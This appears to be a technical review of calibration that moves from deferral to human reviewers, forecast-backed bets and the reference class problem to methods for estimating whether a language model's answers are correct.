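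Rabanser and Papernot tested three image networks on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling improved the ECE of all three but barely changed how well they selected which images to answer. Averaging five separately trained networks improved this selection the most, because it changed the images' ranking by confidence.

They also describe a useful check, which is to train a second model to predict from the input whether the classifier will be right. If the second model predicts this better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence doesn't reflect some of the errors. In the running example, a second model that could tell A from B would reveal the problem.

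### Handing a case to a person

If abstaining means paying someone to review the case, the system must determine whether the expected loss from its own answer exceeds the price of the review. A good ranking alone is not enough for this. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a review, which always finds the right answer, costs 0.2. The constant classifier assigns every answer a 30 percent chance of being wrong, so every case goes to review, at a cost of 0.2 each. The best policy is to answer inputs of kind A, at an expected cost of 0.1 each, and send only inputs of kind B for review. This policy costs 0.15 per case on average.

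Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, study how to estimate this expected loss for a given input. The expected loss is the average of the losses under each possible label, weighted by q(x). If every wrong answer has a loss of 1, it is one minus the true probability of the predicted label. They prove that when the expected loss is estimated from predicted class probabilities, the average error of the estimates is at most the largest possible loss times the average total error in those probabilities. Good probabilities for individual inputs therefore give good loss estimates, but good loss estimates don't require good probabilities for every label. When all mistakes have the same loss, a system can make perfect decisions about review even if it divides the remaining probability wrongly among the labels it didn't predict.

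Vasilyev and colleagues estimated the loss of a weak image network on CIFAR-10 photographs, where its average loss was 1.30. Because each photograph has one label, they could compare the estimates only with the losses that occurred. Estimates using a stronger network's probabilities had an average absolute error of 0.28, compared with 0.96 using the weak network's own probabilities. Temperature scaling the stronger network's probabilities raised the error to 1.71. They suggest that scaling corrects probabilities for groups but can distort individual ones. That can happen, but such a large increase from changing one parameter is surprising and may be specific to this setup.

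More accurate estimates usually, but not always, led to better decisions about when to hand over a case. With a second, more accurate network and a review cost of 0.5, one set of estimates had an average error of 0.48 and led to a total cost of 0.38 per image. Another set had a larger error, 0.62, but led to a total cost of 0.26. As with yes-or-no decisions, an error matters only if it moves the estimate across the threshold.

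### When the person also makes mistakes

Human reviewers make mistakes, so the system needs to identify the inputs on which the person is more likely to be right than the model. Suppose a model is right on 80 percent of scans of every type, while a radiologist is right on 95 percent of one type and 55 percent of another, equally common type. A system that uses only the radiologist's average accuracy of 75 percent would never hand over a scan. A system that can distinguish the two types would hand over the first and raise the team's accuracy from 80 to 87.5 percent.

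Nalisnick and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the component that assigns cases is calibrated for the person's accuracy within groups of inputs. They show that it makes the best assignments if and only if those groups separate the inputs on which the person should decide from the rest. The theorem assumes that the model's confidence equals its chance of being right, so it does not cover confidence errors that cancel out within a group.

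The problem is harder if the person has information that the system lacks. If the radiologist can tell the two types of scan apart only by talking to the patient, the system cannot identify which scans to hand over, so it cannot gain the extra 7.5 percentage points, even with more labeled scans.

An alternative is to ask both the person and the model about every case and combine their answers. This can use the person's private information, but it creates other problems. One method multiplies the model's probability for each label by how often the person gives that answer when the label is correct. Suppose the model correctly gives an input a 0.9 probability of being positive, and a person who is right 80 percent of the time on each label also answers "positive". The combined probability is

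0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.97.

If the person saw only the features the model already used, the right answer is still 0.9, but the method gives a different answer because it counts the same evidence twice.

Nalisnick and colleagues tested this method with 28,997 human classifications of images. They varied an image network's calibration by changing its temperature and found that the best-calibrated version never produced the best combined predictions. They then used other classifiers to simulate people on a set of skin-lesion images. The best-calibrated image model produced the best combined predictions when the simulated person saw only the patient's age, sex and lesion location, but not when the simulated person also saw the image. This pattern held in 55 of 56 further checks with noisy or biased simulated people.

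A second result concerns the information lost when a person gives only an answer. A doctor who says "cancer" might be 55 or 95 percent sure, but the combined predictor receives the same input in both cases. In a simulation, a predictor that made the best possible use of the model's probability and the person's answer was perfectly calibrated within the model's groups. Within the groups for which the person was calibrated, its ECE was 0.09 when the model and the person shared information and 0.14 when they did not. The theorem about assigning cases has no comparable test with real human decisions.

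In the most common kind of team, a person sees the model's prediction and makes the final decision. Calibrated confidence doesn't necessarily help here either. Nalisnick and colleagues describe one study in which people did better with confidence scores that were deliberately too high or too low, and another in which the benefit of seeing scores did not depend on their calibration. One explanation is that people combine the scores with their own information, so the model would need to be calibrated within groups defined by the person's confidence as well.

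### Insurance against a wrong probability

Zhao and Ermon (2021), in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, try to protect the decision maker by having the forecaster back each prediction with a bet, without correcting the individual probabilities.

In their example, Alice is considering a medical product that gains her $10 if it works and loses her $2 if it does not. The forecaster gives it a 50 percent chance of working, so she expects to gain $4, but she has no way to know whether 50 percent is right for her. She proposes a bet in which she pays the forecaster $6 if the product works and receives $6 if it fails. The bet is fair if the forecast is right, and it guarantees her the expected $4 either way. If the true chance is only 10 percent, the forecaster loses $4.80 on average.

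For any decision with two outcomes, a suitable stake for the bet is the difference between the person's losses under the two outcomes, so Alice needs to know only her own gains and losses to choose it. The forecaster can also state a margin of error, which makes the bet less generous. With a margin of five percentage points, Alice would be guaranteed $3.40, her expected gain if the chance were 45 percent.

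The forecaster can afford this because gains and losses on different people can cancel. In the running example with a threshold of 0.6, a prediction of 0.7 implies an average gain of 0.1 from acting. If everyone takes the matching bet, the forecaster pays an average of 0.2 for each person of kind B and receives an average of 0.2 for each person of kind A. The gains and losses no longer cancel if people know their own kind and only those of kind B bet. Zhao and Ermon therefore adjust the forecasts and margins over time in response to past losses. They prove that the forecaster's average loss approaches zero even if some people bet only to exploit the forecaster. However, halving the bound on the average loss takes more than 16 times as many decisions.

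The scheme also needs a forecaster who is willing and able to pay, a limit on the stakes, outcomes that everyone can observe, and a long series of decisions. Money must be able to compensate for a bad outcome, which is plausible for a late flight but less so for a missed cancer.

Zhao and Ermon used 2015 flight records to simulate an airline that offered such bets as delay insurance. Both the airline's revenue and the total benefit to the airline and its passengers rose. The gain came from cautious passengers, who without the insurance assumed the worst about delays and often chose not to fly. The simulation illustrates how the scheme could work, but it assumed how passengers would behave and did not test how real customers would respond.

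The bet guarantees the gain expected under the forecast, but it does not correct a wrong decision. In the running example, people of kind B still act when they should not, and the average loss of 0.05 remains in the system as a whole. The bet also does not help someone who decides not to act because of a wrong forecast. If the forecaster gave the product a 10 percent chance of working, Alice would expect to lose $0.80 and would decline it. If the true chance were 90 percent, she would miss an expected gain of $8.80 and receive no payment to make up for it.

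## Does a single input have one true probability?

An input has one true probability only relative to a chosen set of features and a population. In the running example, kind A's true probability of 0.9 holds only for the features used so far. A new measurement might split kind A into two equally common groups with true probabilities of 1.0 and 0.8. A classifier that gives 0.9 to all of kind A would then be off by 0.1 for each of these inputs, although it was right for each of them under the old features.

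The value of 0.9 is still correct given the original features, because it is the average of 1.0 and 0.8. Whenever more features are used to divide a group of inputs, the true probabilities of the inputs still average to that of the group. For someone without the new measurement, 0.9 is still the best estimate. Another measurement might divide the 0.8 half into inputs with probabilities of 1.0 and 0.6. If enough detail determines every label, further divisions eventually leave only probabilities of 0 and 1.

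### The reference class problem

We usually assign a probability to a single case by taking the frequency in some group that contains it, called its reference class. Every case belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and the difficulty of choosing among them is called the reference class problem. The problem goes back to the philosophers John Venn and Hans Reichenbach.

Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, asks how likely a student called Karl is to fail a statistics exam. We could use the share of Karl's other exams that he fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics. If students can retake exams as often as they like, we could also use the share of Karl's attempts at the statistics exam that he fails. These frequencies usually differ, and each seems reasonable to someone who knows only the results used to calculate it.

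Even Karl's own attempts, which look like the best choice, may not give the risk on his first attempt. Suppose each failure damages his confidence and makes the next failure more likely. Dawid compares this to an urn with one red and one green ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, returns it and adds another of the same color. The share of red draws eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, depending on luck in the early draws. Even if it settles at 90 percent, the first draw had only a 50 percent chance of being red.

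Using everything we know about Karl may not give us one true probability either, because each added detail shrinks the group of similar students until only Karl is left. Dawid sees no reason to assume that the group's frequency would settle at a stable value before then, and little evidence that it does.

### Starting from the individual forecasts

Having found no satisfactory way from group frequencies to individual probabilities, Dawid tries the opposite direction. A forecaster gives a probability of rain for each day, and we ask which frequencies these forecasts have to match. Suppose it rains every second day and the forecaster always says 50 percent:

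| Days on which forecasts must match the frequency of rain | Result for this forecaster |
|---|---|
| All days together | passes |
| Days with the same forecast | passes |
| Any set fixed in advance, such as odd-numbered days | fails |
| Any set chosen using the forecaster's information, such as days after a dry day | fails |

The second test is marginal calibration. The last test is much stronger and resembles multicalibration over every group that someone could compute from the available information.

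This last test almost determines the individual forecasts. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass the test over an endless sequence of days, the difference between their forecasts must shrink toward zero. If the first forecast instead exceeded the second by at least 0.1 on infinitely many days, anyone with the same information could pick out those days. The two average forecasts on those days would differ by at least 0.1, so they could not both match the frequency of rain.

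The result still does not constrain any finite set of forecasts. If a forecaster changes the forecasts for 1,000 days to any other values, the average over N days moves by at most 1,000/N, which approaches zero as N grows, so the forecaster still passes the test. The changed forecasts could include tomorrow's. Dawid also notes that no method can guarantee forecasts that pass for every possible sequence of weather. A forecaster who also uses wind speed will generally arrive at different forecasts, which average to the old ones.

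Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist. He advises a forecaster to state a personal probability, meaning the odds at which the forecaster would bet. Others can then judge it by how well the forecaster's past forecasts matched the frequencies in suitable groups. For a parole decision, he would accept a forecast based on only a few characteristics, perhaps ones specified by law. Such a forecast is less informative about the prisoner but easier to test.

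### Does a score mean the same for everyone?

Writers on algorithmic fairness often defend calibration within groups by saying that a risk score then means the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that this argument assumes a solution to the reference class problem. In Hu's example, eight equally large groups of people all receive a risk score of 8. The table shows how many in each group have the predicted outcome:

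| | Men aged 35 | Women aged 35 | Men aged 20 | Women aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80% | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| White | 100% | 60% | 90% | 70% |

If a score of 8 means 80 percent, it is calibrated within each race, each age and each combination of the two, but not within each sex, because the averages are 92.5 percent for men and 67.5 percent for women.

Emily is white, female and 20 years old. Her score of 8 suggests a probability of 80 percent if we consider her race alone or her age alone, 67.5 percent if we consider only her sex, and 70 percent if we consider all three. The score's calibration within races does not determine which figure to use for her.

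If x consists of the score and these three characteristics, q(x) is 0.7, the frequency in the most specific group considered so far. But Hu points out that further information, for example that Emily has a disability, could change the figure again. And if we knew the right group for each person, we could look up its frequency directly and would not need calibration to interpret the score.

Hu also argues that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group, including the group of cases it gets wrong. This is true only if groups can be defined using the outcomes, because a classifier that outputs q(x) is calibrated within every group defined by the features in x. Hu's main point still holds, because q(x) itself depends on which features x includes.

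### Is the reference class problem a real problem?

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, agrees that the probability depends on the group but denies that this is a problem. On this view, every probability comes from a prediction method, which consists of a way to describe the case and a rule that turns the description into a number. Even the odds in roulette depend on a description that leaves out how the ball and wheel are moving. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted outcomes better than those odds.

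The actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent, a figure that apparently came from data on women with certain gene mutations. Dawid asks whether she was right to treat it as her own risk. Höltgen says she was, as long as we remember that the figure depends on the method that produced it.

Höltgen judges predictions by whether they add up to the number of events that occur in the sets we care about. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day counts as a loss of 1 and getting caught in the rain without one counts as a loss of 3. Carrying an umbrella then has the lower expected loss when the probability of rain is above 0.25. If the forecast is 0.5 on 40 days and 0.1 on 60 days, and both are calibrated, it will rain on 20 of the 40 days and 6 of the 60. Following the rule will lead to a loss of 20 from needless umbrellas and 18 from getting wet,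 or 38 in total. Always carrying an umbrella would lead to a loss of 74, and never carrying one to a loss of 78. We can calculate these totals without knowing which days will be rainy.

By the same reasoning, an organization with enough data has a reason to prefer narrow groups. Suppose an action is worthwhile for people whose probability is above 75 percent, and the gain per person is the probability minus that threshold. In Hu's example, acting on everyone with a score of 8 gains 0.05 per person on average, while acting only on the five groups above 75 percent gains about 0.09. The organization can therefore choose among reference classes by their results, without deciding which one gives the true probability.

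This helps Emily less, because she has only one outcome. Höltgen concedes that for a few serious decisions, such as the choice of a cancer treatment, we can't expect predictions to be calibrated on such a small set. A good past record still gives some reason to trust the prediction, but there may also be reason to be more cautious about risk. So the reference class problem largely disappears for someone choosing a policy for many cases, but Hu's question of what to believe about one person remains open.

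### What to do when two models disagree

Choosing the features doesn't settle the prediction either, because two models can use the same features and still disagree. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove that such a disagreement can't be widespread for long among people who accept the same data and are willing to correct their models. Their procedure uses labeled examples on which neither model was trained:

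1. Find all inputs on which the two predictions differ by more than a tolerance ε. Stop if they make up less than a share α of the population.
2. Divide these inputs into those where model 1 gives the higher probability and those where model 2 does.
3. In each set, compare each model's average prediction with the frequency of positives. The two averages differ by more than ε, so at least one of them must be off by more than ε/2.
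4. Take the model and set with the largest squared error, weighted by the size of the set. Shift that model's predictions in that set by the error, and start again.

Suppose a disease has two risk factors, and the four combinations of having or lacking each factor are equally common. Model 1 considers only the first factor, and model 2 considers only the second. Both are calibrated and equally accurate, but they differ by 0.2 for everyone with exactly one factor. With a tolerance of 0.05, the procedure makes four shifts:

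| | Both factors | First only | Second only | Neither | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Model 1 at the start | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Model 2 at the start | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Both models at the end | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.195 |

Each shift lowers the Brier score of the model it corrects, as in multicalibration, so the procedure has to stop. Roth and colleagues prove that every step lowers the score by at least αε²/16, even when the shifts are slightly rounded. If α is 0.05, ε is 0.1 and both models start with a score of 0.20, there can be at most 12,800 steps.

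The number of labels needed to reconcile the models grows roughly as 1/(α³ε²), however complex the models are. Estimating the frequency to within ε in a single group that makes up a share α of the population takes roughly 1/(αε²) labels. For α = 0.05, reconciling the models therefore takes about 400 times as many labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Researchers still often find equally accurate models that disagree. Roth and colleagues explain that training usually searches within a fixed class of models, such as small decision trees, and a corrected model may fall outside that class.

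The procedure guarantees that the models will agree, but not that their predictions will be correct. In the example, the models end up agreeing on everyone but are still off by 0.1 for people with both factors or neither. An ordinary calibration check would now reveal this error, because 90 percent of the people who receive a prediction of 0.8 have the disease. But if the labels are fixed and follow no visible pattern, two models can agree from the start and both be wrong for every input without any check revealing it.

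Some disagreement can also remain. Roth and colleagues imagine two models that agree on 99 percent of people but not on someone called Kasey. In that case, Roth and colleagues cannot tell what Kasey's true probability is. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or using the prediction that is more favorable to the person, which is practical because these cases are rare. More data can reduce the share of people on whom the models disagree but never quite eliminate it.

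### Questions with only one right answer

Let x be a question with a definite answer, together with a language model's reply, and let the label be whether that reply is right. Every copy of x then has the same label, so the true probability is 0 or 1. A classifier is therefore calibrated at the instance level only if it assigns probability 1 to right replies and 0 to wrong ones. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) defines replies as right or wrong in this way for mathematical problems with known solutions. By contrast, if the probability is the share of people who would choose a label, its true value for a single sentence can be 0.7.

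A confidence of 0.7 can still be the correct value for less detailed information. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. The true probability that its answer is right therefore depends on what x contains:

| Contents of x | True probability that the model's answer is right |
|---|---|
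| The topic | the model's accuracy on questions about that topic |
| The question | its success rate over repeated attempts at that question |
| The question and the answer it gave | 0 or 1 |

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) measures the success rate directly by drawing several independent answers to the same question, grading each one and taking the average. The average is as noisy as a vote share from the same number of annotators. It holds only for that model and the evidence it received, and computing it requires the right answer. *Blind Spots* (2026) uses success rates to judge forecasts that models make before they attempt command-line tasks. A forecast of 0.7 can be exactly right for a single task at that stage, but once the model has produced an answer, 0.7 can no longer be the true probability that this answer is right. *CALIBER* (2026) likewise separates confidence stated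 before the model reasons from confidence stated afterwards, because the two can draw on different information.

A success rate also differs from how confident the model should be. If a model is justified in assigning 70 percent probability to one of two possible answers, it should give that answer every time, and it will be right on 70 percent of such questions. If it instead chose between the answers at random with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, it would be right on only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) criticizes many studies for treating the probability that a model generates an answer as its confidence in that answer.

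### Agreement is not correctness

Users normally don't have the right answer, so they can't compute a success rate. A common substitute is to ask the model the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as its confidence. This fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, because agreement is then 100 percent even though the success rate is 0.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured how well agreement predicts whether the most common answer is right. The correlation was positive in all 12 comparisons but never above 0.6. When at least 80 percent of the answers from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Tan and colleagues that methods based on agreement do worse than chance at detecting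 mistakes a model repeats on every attempt. Such mistakes have perfect agreement, so these methods rate them above the many right answers that have less.

Confidence based on agreement between answers can also be too low. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model for an over-the-counter headache drug. Out of 20 answers, 6 are acetaminophen, 12 are ibuprofen and 2 are wrong. Although 90 percent of the answers are right, acetaminophen gets a confidence of only 6/20 = 0.3.

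They tested this on 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers. The results for Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, were:

| Number of right answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Confidence based on agreement | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| Confidence stated by the model | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

Agreement was close to accuracy on questions with one right answer. As the number of right answers increased from one to six, accuracy rose but agreement fell, by 15 percentage points for this model and by 6 for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Agreement probably fell more for the larger model because that model could give more of the right answers and alternated among them.

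Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities the model assigned to its sampled answers. On a mix of all four kinds of question, a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.3 percent for agreement. The gain is small, and these percentages reflect only the ranking of the confidences, not their values. If the model assigned nearly all its probability to a single wrong answer, that answer would still receive a high confidence.

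### Learning from a record of right and wrong answers

Another approach is to train a model to predict whether an answer will be right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) first tested whether a language model has special knowledge of its own abilities. They trained two models to predict from the question alone whether Llama 3 70B would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6 percent of the time, and those of Qwen2.5 72B, a model from another company, were right 78.2 percent of the time. But Llama answered about 78 percent of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well. The test is therefore little evidence that either model could tell which questions Llama would get wrong.

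Predictions improved when the predictor was also given the answer. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model on the records of eight language models, including Llama 3 70B. On new questions from the same benchmark, its ECE for Llama's answers was 0.025, compared with 0.200 when Llama evaluated its own answers. But it still misclassified 18 percent of the answers. Assuming the usual cutoff of 0.5, each of those answers received a probability at least 0.5 away from the correct value of 0 or 1. The low ECE means these errors largely canceled out among answers with similar predictions.

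The predictor's calibration also depended on the population of questions. On a set of trivia questions, its ECE rose to 0.105. Recalibrating with 5 percent of the new data lowered the ECE to 0.031 but did not change the ranking of the answers.
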